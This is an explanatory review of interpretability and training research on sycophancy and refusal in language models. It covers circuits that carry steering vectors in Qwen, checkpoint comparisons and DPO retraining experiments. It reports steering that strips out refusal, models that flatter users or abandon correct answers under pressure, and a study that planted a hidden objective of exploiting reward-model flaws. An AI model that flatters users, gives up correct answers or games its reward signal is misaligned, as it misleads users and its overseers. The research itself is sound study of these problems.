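The steering applied to every token of the prompt and the reply. It pushed the model away from refusal at layer 15, and away from sycophancy at layer 20 using the response direction. GPT-4.1-mini rated the sycophancy of each reply from 0 to 100.

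| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the circuit | 8,000 of 194,117 | 2,998 of 70,157 |
| F | 87.05% | 91.63% |
| N | 99.69% | 99.68% |
| No steering | 98.44% refused | Score 80.2 |
| Full steering | 3.13% | 38.7 |
| Steering only through the circuit | 9.38% | 39.4 |
| Steering only through a random circuit | 98.44% | 79.7 |
| Steering with the circuit blocked | 98.44% | 80.0 |
| Steering with a random circuit blocked | 7.81% | 37.0 |

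In each case, a circuit of about 4% of the later edges carries nearly all of the steering effect. For sycophancy, steering through the circuit alone lowers the score by 40.8 points, compared with 41.5 for full steering. Blocking the circuit removes almost all of the effect. On their own, these results might well suggest that this is Qwen's sycophancy circuit.

### What the instruction changes

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also studied how Qwen becomes sycophantic without steering. They gave it each question twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be. This is a natural contrast, because they changed only the prompt and did not intervene in the model's computation.

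#### Replacing the coordinate

They first measured how much of the instruction's effect passes through the response direction. In the run with the sycophantic instruction, they replaced the layer-20 coordinate along that direction with its value at the matching token under the other instruction, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Because the replacement is paired, the fall in sycophancy is a total indirect effect.

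For this test, Qwen did not write its own replies. The researchers fed it a stored sycophantic answer and a stored normal answer to each question, and calculated

margin = (mean log-probability of the sycophantic answer's tokens) − (mean log-probability of the normal answer's tokens)

The margin was 0.2508 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.1460 under the other, so the instruction's total effect was 0.3968.

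| What they replaced at layer 20 | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
|---|---|
| The coordinate | 29.73% |
| Everything except the coordinate | 48.51% |
| The complete state | 80.80% |

The first two figures are not separate parts of the third, because each comes from an experiment in which everything else kept its sycophantic value. In the small model, replacing m lowers the score by 6 and replacing the part of the opinion that bypasses m lowers it by 7, but replacing both lowers it by only 10. Either replacement alone removes the 3-point interaction between them, so adding their effects counts it twice.

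In Qwen, the first two figures add up to 78.24%, only 2.56 points less than the joint result. Replacing the coordinate first removes 29.73% of the effect, and replacing it after everything else removes another 80.80 − 48.51 = 32.29%. On average, the coordinate therefore accounts for about 30% to 32% of the effect and the rest of the state for about 49% to 51%, depending on which is replaced first. Interactions on individual questions could still be larger and cancel out in the average.

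Even replacing the complete state leaves 19.2% of the effect. The replacement covers only the answer tokens, so later attention heads can probably still attend to the instruction in the prompt.

#### Circuits from the instruction to the output

The researchers used the difference between the two instructions as the contrast and searched for circuits that run from the prompt to the output. These circuits, which carry the instruction's effect, are much larger than the transmission circuit.

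| | 9,776 edges | 99,979 edges |
|---|---|---|
| F | 16.9% | 76.8% |
| N | 101.1% | 100.2% |
| Normal sycophancy score | 81.95 | 80.53 |
| Score with only the circuit kept | 27.38 | 75.07 |
| Score with the circuit removed | 20.35 | 20.46 |

F and N here measure Qwen's preference between the stored answers, while the last three rows give the judge's ratings of replies Qwen wrote. The smaller circuit was tested on 32 questions and the larger one was rated on 64. Qwen scored 22.84 with the non-sycophantic instruction.

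The 9,776-edge circuit is necessary but not sufficient. Removing it makes Qwen about as unsycophantic as the opposite instruction does, but keeping only this circuit barely makes Qwen sycophantic. Like an input to an AND gate, it has its full effect only when other parts of the computation change too. The 99,979-edge circuit comes much closer to passing both tests. Its F is below the 85% criterion, but it restores about 91% of the gap between the judge's scores for the two instructions.

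The necessity results lack a needed control, the removal of an equally large random circuit. Random edges can matter on this task. In another test, removing 50 random edges lowered the score from 80.19 to 72.02, while removing 50 selected edges lowered it to 45.87. Removing thousands of random edges might lower it much further.

Those 50 selected edges also rebuilt only 8.7% of the difference in the response coordinate, so their effect on behaviour must depend largely on other parts of the state.

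#### Where the sycophancy coordinate comes from

The sycophancy coordinates took more edges to reconstruct than the refusal coordinate. A connected circuit for the prompt direction reached F = 101.3% with 16,451 edges, about 24 times as many as for refusal. The largest connected circuit tested for the response direction had 14,656 edges and reached only 77.1%. When the corrupted run used the opposite instruction, 200,000 edges reached only 82.89%.

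The 3,000 top-ranked edges did much better, with F = 103.0% for the prompt direction and 97.9% for the response direction. But they included edges right next to the coordinate and did not form complete paths from the input. A circuit that includes the last steps of a calculation can reproduce the answer even if it leaves out earlier steps the model used to get there.

### How a narrow route and a broad computation can coexist

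The small model shows why a compact transmission circuit need not explain the natural behaviour. When the user states a wrong opinion, the model's score is 12. Steering m by −5 lowers the score to 2, its value when the user states no opinion. Only m's own connections transmit this effect, so blocking them cancels it and using them alone preserves it. As a transmission circuit, they therefore have F = N = 100%.

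These scores would be the same no matter how the opinion normally affected the output. Setting m to its no-opinion value only lowers the score to 6, because part of the opinion's effect bypasses m. Steering made up for this by pushing m down to 0, outside its natural range.

Something similar may have happened in Qwen. In a separate test on 300 questions, the researchers moved each sycophancy coordinate by twice its natural gap between the two instructions. On the earlier dose scale, this takes the coordinate from +1 to about −3, past its value of −1 under the opposite instruction. Changing the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in judged sycophancy, changing the response direction closed 21.0%, and changing both closed 74.9%.

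However, the main figures make the contrast between steering and natural replacement look cleaner than it is. The fall from 80.2 to 38.7 under steering closes roughly 72% of the gap between the instructions, compared with 29.73% for replacing the coordinate. But steering was applied to both the prompt and the reply and measured by a judge's ratings of Qwen's text, whereas replacement was applied only to the answer and measured by the change in log-probabilities. The replacement test alone provides better evidence for a broad computation, because replacing the rest of the state removed more of the effect than replacing the coordinate did.

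### How far the results extend

#### Refusal and sycophancy under different tests

The refusal and sycophancy results are not directly comparable. The refusal circuits rebuild a coordinate after an artificial projection, and the researchers did not search for circuits using harmful and harmless prompts as a natural contrast. For sycophancy, they used both artificial and natural contrasts, and the natural ones gave the broadest circuits. A natural contrast might also give broad circuits for refusal.

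The evidence that refusal steering works through a compact circuit is stronger in other models. Cheng and colleagues found that 8% to 11% of the later edges were enough to recover 85% of its effect in three models from different families. *How Alignment Routes*, a study of twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, also supports a fairly local mechanism for natural refusal, in which an attention "gate" detects certain content and triggers later heads that strengthen the signal to refuse. The gate is a single head in smaller models but a band of heads across neighbouring layers in larger ones. A circuit found in a seven-billion-parameter model may therefore be more compact than its equivalent in a much larger one.

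#### Other kinds of sycophancy

Qwen was sycophantic in these experiments because the prompt told it to be. The judge looked for excessive agreement, praise and validation, so a flattering but accurate reply could score highly. A model that gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees may use a different mechanism.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* and found a much narrower mechanism in one model. They chose questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. Replacing the outputs of four attention heads at the last token with their values from the run without the opinion lowered the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads. The mechanism also depended on what the user said. When the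 user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of Llama's ten most important early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports similar results for multiple-choice questions with four kinds of misleading cue. In three models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, resetting eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the resulting wrong answers. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. But this circuit contributed only modestly to sycophancy when the models wrote free-form answers. Chen and colleagues found more overlap in short trivia answers, where eight of the ten most important early heads matched those for multiple choice.

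These findings are compatible with the broad circuits in Qwen. Changing one letter or name may take only a few attention heads, whereas an instruction to please the user can affect the tone, content and wording of an entire reply. It would help to run the reconstruction and transmission tests on Qwen with a user's opinion in place of the instruction.

In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël traces sycophancy in ten of eleven models to an even more local mechanism, the dominant directions of a single MLP weight matrix. This finding could be compatible with the evidence for attention heads, although the two seem to conflict. Both components could be steps in the same causal process, since disrupting either step would stop the behaviour.

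A model's representation of a trait can also depend on how the model acquired it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, compared models told in a system prompt to love an animal with models fine-tuned to prefer one. The prompted models represented the preference as a broad concept, with associated features such as the animal's size and speed. The fine-tuned models mainly learned to favour the first fragment of the animal's name. A model could likewise represent sycophancy learned in training differently from sycophancy it was instructed to show.

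#### Controls and the choice of circuit

The random controls for the transmission circuits varied the edges but not the direction. They show that the steering effect passed through specific edges, but not that steering in another direction would have failed. This matters for sycophancy because *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that random vectors also reduced it in a Qwen model. Vectors for critical personas, such as a devil's advocate, reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than the random average. Part of their effect, and of the effect of a vector built specifically for sycophancy, may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from the vector's direction.

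The exact edge counts also deserve caution, because EAP-IG can give quite different circuits for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed two EAP-IG settings on a number-comparison task in a Llama model. The resulting circuit and the median circuit shared only 8.6% of their combined edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that circuits also changed when researchers drew new prompts or rephrased the old ones. The behavioural tests of Qwen's circuits are still valid for the circuits the researchers found, but another search might find different circuits that work as well.

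Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Qwen study or a response to it. The most useful replication would test refusal and sycophancy the same way, with natural contrasts for both, random directions as well as random edges as controls, and replies the model writes itself.

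## Why do these tests not show where a behavioural incentive comes from, and what could?

Ablation, steering and mediation analysis change values inside a finished model, but much of an incentive's effect occurs during training. Suppose researchers show beyond doubt that a sycophancy coordinate m rises when a user states an opinion, and that the rise makes the model agree. The model may have learned this because human raters preferred replies that agreed with them, because it imitated conversations in which people politely give way, or because a person's opinion is often decent evidence about the right answer. Any of these histories could produce the same m, so telling them apart requires evidence about the training itself.

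### Three meanings of "origin"

A question about where sycophancy comes from could concern the prompt, the model's computation or its training.

| Meaning of "origin" | Example for sycophancy | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The input that triggers the behaviour | The user writes "I think the answer is B" | Change the prompt |
| The earliest internal computation that produces the mediator | Attention heads bring the user's opinion to the token where the model answers | Intervene upstream of the mediator |
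| The training signal that made the behaviour pay | Raters gave higher marks to replies that agreed with them | Train again with a different signal |

The paired prompts in a mediation analysis test what triggers the behaviour, and the experiment on reconstruction circuits in Qwen was an attempt to find the internal computation behind it. Neither experiment varies the training signal, which is what people usually mean by an incentive.

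A model could also have an incentive that arises from something it computes now, if it favours agreement because, for example, it predicts that agreeing will please the user. Interventions could in principle find such a computation, but they would have to distinguish it from a judgement that the user is probably right, which could raise m by the same amount.

### What an intervention on m leaves out

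We can write the small model as m = f(u) and y = g(u, m). Under do(m = v), the score becomes g(u, v), which does not depend on f. Two models with the same g therefore give the same score for every input u and value v, even if they compute m differently.

Steering and mediation analysis use slightly more information, because steering starts from the values that m takes naturally and mediation analysis copies them. Their results depend on f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 5, but not on how the model computes these values.

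Suppose a single unit supplies the whole term 3u in one version of the small model, while three units each supply u in another. The table gives the scores when the user states a wrong opinion.

| Intervention | One unit supplies 3u | Three units each supply u |
|---|---|---|
| None | m = 5, score 12 | m = 5, score 12 |
| Set m to 2 | Score 6 | Score 6 |
| Set m to 0 | Score 2 | Score 2 |
| Set one upstream unit to 0 | m = 2, score 6, no agreement | m = 4, score 10, agreement |

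Intervening on a single unit upstream of m distinguishes the two versions, which no intervention on m can do. Researchers can repeat this step, working back towards the prompt and learning more about how the model computes m each time.

Ablation and steering experiments cannot show which training signal produced a behavioural incentive. A run's output depends on the weights, the prompt and any intervention, and training affects the run only through the weights. If two training histories end in the same weights, no experiment on the finished model can tell them apart.

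For example, suppose the coefficient of u in m = 2 + 3u starts at 0 before training. In one training run, raters reward agreement, and the coefficient climbs until a penalty on large changes stops it at 3. In another, the model imitates transcripts of polite conversations, and a coefficient of 3 fits them best. The finished models are identical, but to correct the behaviour, the first developer should change the instructions to raters and the second should change the transcripts.

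Real training runs rarely end in exactly the same weights, so a finished model may contain clues about how it was trained. Researchers would need to know what traces each kind of training leaves to interpret those clues, and they can only learn that by experimenting on training.

### Bottlenecks and spread-out pathways

The shape of a mechanism also doesn't reliably show how many sources it has. Suppose the small model's mediator is m = 2 + 3u + 3s, where s is 1 if the system prompt contains an instruction to please people. Both triggers act through m, and lowering m weakens the effect of both. The model could still have learned the two responses from different data at different times, so finding this shared mediator would not show that sycophancy has a single cause. The refusal direction could likewise collect signals from separate detectors for weapons, fraud and self-harm.

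A single source can also act through many components. If one unit carries the user's opinion to a hundred later components and each adds a hundredth of the effect, no single later component will look important. The sycophancy coordinate in Qwen carried only about 30% of the effect of an instruction to be sycophantic, even though changing the instruction was the only source of that effect. We know this only because the researchers wrote the instruction. Nobody can know the source of a trained behaviour in the same way unless they control the training signal.

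### Tracing the user's opinion upstream

Chen and colleagues have made one of the most careful attempts to trace sycophancy upstream. A head may affect a sycophantic answer simply because it helps to produce every answer, so they added a prompt that changes the model's answer for a legitimate reason.

In the example, the right answer to a question is helium, labelled D, and hydrogen is labelled B. When the user wrongly suggests B, the model answers B. The extra prompt contains no opinion but swaps the two labels, so B is now correct and the model again answers B. A component that matters after the swap is probably involved in retrieving answers generally, while one that matters only after the user's suggestion is more likely to carry the user's opinion.

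They copied the residual stream at the last token from the ordinary prompt into each of the other two prompts, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this had almost no effect on the label-swapped run before layer 17. In the run with the opinion, it began to restore the right answer around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

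Individual heads showed the same division. The size of a head's effect in one comparison correlated strongly with its effect in the other among later heads (r = 0.85), but only weakly among earlier heads (r = 0.26). Some earlier heads mattered mainly when the user stated an opinion. Zeroing one of these "opinion heads" raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the user's opinion was wrong, and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6 points.

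Opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer rather than the answer itself. Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming an option. Chen and colleagues also copied head outputs from one trivia question to an unrelated one. Copying answer-retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer more probable in the second. Copying opinion heads had only about a fifth of this effect, presumably because the new prompt contained nothing for the pointer to refer to.

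These results explain how the model detects the user's opinion, but not why it defers to it. A model that argued against the user's opinion would also need opinion heads, and ablating them would stop the arguments. In the small model, the opinion heads would supply u, while the tendency to agree depends on how later parts use u.

Data that could address this may already exist. Chen and colleagues analysed only questions on which a wrong opinion changed the model's answer. In Llama, at least one wrong opinion did so on 32.8% of the questions that the model reliably answered correctly, and none did on the other two-thirds. If the opinion heads carried an equally strong signal on those remaining questions, deference would depend on how later layers weigh the opinion. A weaker signal would suggest that the decision happens earlier.

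When the user only asks "Are you sure?", the user gives no preferred answer for the opinion heads to point to. Different heads matter in this case. They often encode the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress that answer. Sycophancy may therefore have more than one internal origin, even within a single model.

### What would justify a stronger claim?

Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their experiments can support. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term *equivalence class* for a set of explanations that the available experiments can't tell apart. They illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. Similarly,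 an intervention on an upstream unit distinguishes the two versions of the small model. To distinguish two training histories that lead to the same model, researchers would have to change the training.

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish claims about correlations, the average effects of interventions, and what would have happened on one particular input. They compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The stronger reading often comes from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

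Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification". A high faithfulness score shows that an intervention had the expected effect. To conclude that a circuit is *the* cause, a researcher must also assume, for example, that the circuit includes every causal pathway and that patching did not activate a dormant one. Lin and Liu want authors to list such assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it were false.

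They found no section on these assumptions in any of ten prominent papers, and eight papers relied wholly or partly on a validation score instead. Their larger audit of 30 papers is weaker evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found such a section in the main text. The coders also agreed on how much the authors had disclosed for only 57% of papers. The recommendation is sensible even if the exact numbers are different.

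Not everyone thinks researchers need to identify the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues attribute a pragmatic view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who propose choosing test tasks on which success would advance some ultimate goal, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. A company that needs to make a deployed chatbot less sycophantic this week may need only a steering vector that works in realistic tests and does little harm elsewhere.

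Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real one, and that knowing which explanations the evidence rules out helps to predict when it will. Which view is more useful seems to depend on how much the intended use differs from the tests. The pragmatic view works well for controlling an existing model under familiar conditions, but it is less useful to a developer about to train the next model, because a successful steering vector does not show which training data to change.

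### When does preference training reward agreement?

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns from people's or another model's preferences between replies. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these preferences to train a reward model that scores replies, then trains the chatbot to score highly.

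Researchers have traditionally suspected that preference training causes sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views (recounted in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). This shows that the data contained an incentive for sycophancy, but not how much of a particular model's sycophancy resulted from it.

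Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such an incentive will change behaviour. They assume that training finds the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the base model. The trained model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x is then

π_trained(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where r is the reward, β is the strength of optimisation, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

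Suppose every reply that agrees with a user's false claim earns a reward of 1, every correction earns 0, and β = 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.72. A base model that agrees 20% of the time ends up agreeing about 40% of the time, one that agrees 1% of the time ends up at about 2.7%, and one that never agrees stays at 0%.

If rewards vary within each group, the change in the probability of agreement is

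p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_correct) / Z

where p is the base model's probability of agreeing, and each M is the average of e^(βr) over replies of that kind. For the 20% example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34 ≈ 0.20, as before. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones when β is large. Agreement can then increase even though corrections earn more on average.

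In the formula, the base model supplies some probability of agreeing, and the reward multiplies it. This suggests that asking whether sycophancy comes from pretraining *or* preferences is partly a false choice. As with the interaction in the small model, there may be no unique way to divide the resulting sycophancy between them.

Shapira and colleagues report that reward gaps were common in their experiments and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. But their equations describe an ideal optimum, so they show what a biased reward would do, not whether a particular chatbot's sycophancy arose this way.

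### Comparing checkpoints

If preference training creates sycophancy, a model should become sycophantic at that stage. Researchers can test this on the few models whose developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each training stage.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy in three such models. The table gives the results for two of the models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. "Final" is the checkpoint after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

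| Sycophantic responses | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when challenged | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or indulges the user in giving advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
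| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy is in place before preference training begins.

The 92% figure slightly understates the possible role of preference training, because a model with no tendency to agree or disagree would score 50% on the opinion test rather than 0%. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3 was 83% as sycophantic after SFT as it was after preference training, which is still a large share.

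Yang and colleagues also built a sycophancy direction for each model and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. SFT and preference examples had similar average activations in two of the three models, and the SFT stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples. But preference training adjusts a model using the difference between two replies, so average activation and the number of examples are not the best measures of its influence. The preferred replies activated the direction more than the rejected ones in all three models. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many named people and words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly reflect a warm tone.

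Other chatbots that had already undergone preference training wrote much of the SFT data. Sycophancy that a model acquires in SFT could therefore still come from human raters, through an earlier model.

#### Deference and giving in

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed because they measured different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the prompt included a claim about the answer, and sometimes the user objected after the model had answered.

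They also separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. If gap₀ is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, in log-odds, and gap is the lead after the suggestion, then

push = gap₀ − gap

and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as gap₀. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a claim pushes it by 2, so it switches. If later training raises the lead to 5 and the push to 4, the model keeps its answer, even though the claim now moves it twice as far. A count of changed answers would make the trained model look less sycophantic.

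Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim shifted its answers more than a claim from a stranger with a poor record. Later training mostly widened the differences between sources without reversing their order. Even the statement "One of the listed options is B" made B more likely. Merely mentioning an option accounted for at least half of the professor's effect, and that part of the apparent deference requires no incentive to please anyone.

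The results were quite different when the user objected to an answer. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three testable base models gave up at most 20% of their right answers at nearly every level of certainty. All the later checkpoints gave in more often than their base models. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer after the model had replied, the later checkpoints adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same claim was in the original prompt.

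Chen and colleagues' comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version fits this account. Seven of the ten most important early heads for a stated opinion were the same in both models. The ten strongest heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. Choosing the heads by their strength in the tuned model exaggerates the growth somewhat, but the answer-retrieval heads hardly changed. Later training seems to have amplified an existing route for opinions. The same comparison for the "Are you sure?" heads would test whether later training created that mechanism, but Chen and colleagues did not make it.

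#### The same amount on different questions

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They gave each model a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and measured how much more often the model abandoned it under pressure than after a neutral remark.

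In most lineages, both deference and giving in appeared before SFT or preference training. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining phase, and by 59 points two thousand steps later, after the developers had added data containing instructions. A "base model" may therefore have been trained on more than ordinary text.

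This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that base models rarely give in. One likely reason is that Huang and Cai's questions had only two possible answers, so an objection to one implies the other. Yao and colleagues' base models also gave in more on a dataset with two options. Models may also abandon an answer more readily if they did not choose it themselves.

Huang and Cai then tried to predict which questions Tülu 3 8B gives in on under pressure, starting from how an earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure. Adding data on how Tülu's own preference-trained checkpoint behaved under pressure removed 85% of the remaining error, which is unsurprising because that checkpoint is nearly the finished model. Using data from another model trained from the same base instead removed only 19%, so two models with the same pretraining can be vulnerable on different questions. Pretraining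 may supply much of the general tendency to give in, while later training determines on which questions the model does so.

Checkpoint comparisons identify a training stage, but each stage changes the data, the training objective and the conversation format at the same time. To find out which of these supplied the incentive, researchers have to vary one of them while holding the others fixed.

### Retraining with a different signal

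Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The model gave up right answers to exam questions 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after preference training. Preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

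For much of this data, the developers took every chosen reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected reply from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. They assumed that the larger model writes better, and no person compared the replies. But Qwen3-32B was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a challenge.

Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 from its SFT checkpoint on these pairs, then again with the labels reversed. The prompts and replies were the same in both runs.

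| Training after SFT | Gives up right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B chosen, Qwen3-0.6B rejected | 35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B chosen, Qwen3-32B rejected | 0.6% |

The choice of which replies to reward clearly caused the difference, yet the replies contained almost no visible sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and none showed a model giving in to a false correction. A judge model rated the chosen replies as agreeing slightly less with the user than the rejected ones. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen reply only 10.6% of the time.

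The mathematics of DPO suggests how this could happen. If teacher C writes all the chosen replies and teacher R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each teacher gives to reply y. Training on this reward makes the student more like C and less like R in general, including on kinds of conversation that are not in the data. Across 15 retrained models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

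The signal was also spread across the dataset. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible had little effect, whereas a random 75,000 produced the full increase. Fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone gave less than half the increase, so the contrast with the rejected replies was important.

This is the strongest evidence here about a training signal, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause. But the result depends on the replacement, as an ablation's does. The original labels have a log-ratio of +3.1 and the reversed labels −3.1, so reversing them does much more than remove the signal. A neutral replacement would use two equally sycophantic teachers. The larger teachers were also often more sycophantic, which makes it hard to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of ability. Pairing teachers of equal ability but different sycophancy would help.

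The results agree with those of Yang and colleagues more than the two titles suggest. Both studies found that preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to give up right answers and Tülu 3 slightly less likely. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate at which it gave up right answers more than doubled, so the effect depends on how developers build the preference data. The increase in OLMo 3 differs greatly between the studies (20 points compared with 3.3), perhaps because Yang and colleagues' challenges were more persuasive. They included made-up justifications and citations, and already worked 60.5% of the time on the SFT checkpoint.

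Blank and colleagues studied one kind of sycophancy in models of seven to eight billion parameters. Their finding also leaves open where Qwen3-32B acquired its own sycophancy.

### Planting an objective

Researchers can test their methods for finding an incentive by training one into a model themselves. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, first taught a language model about supposed flaws in the reward models that developers use, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other flaws that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than separate habits.

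Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three discovered it. Their methods included examining internal features, probing the model's behaviour and searching its training data. All three had access to the training data, so their success does not show that someone could recover the objective from the weights alone.

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they can check whether an investigation identifies it correctly, which they cannot do with natural sycophancy. But Marks and colleagues' model was trained on explicit descriptions of what reward models favour, and an incentive that arises by accident may leave less evidence in the model. A more direct test of whether a model's internals reveal its history would be to train two copies of a model to the same rate of sycophancy, one by rewarding agreement and the other by having it imitate an agreeable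 teacher. Investigators who did not know which was which would then try to tell them apart.
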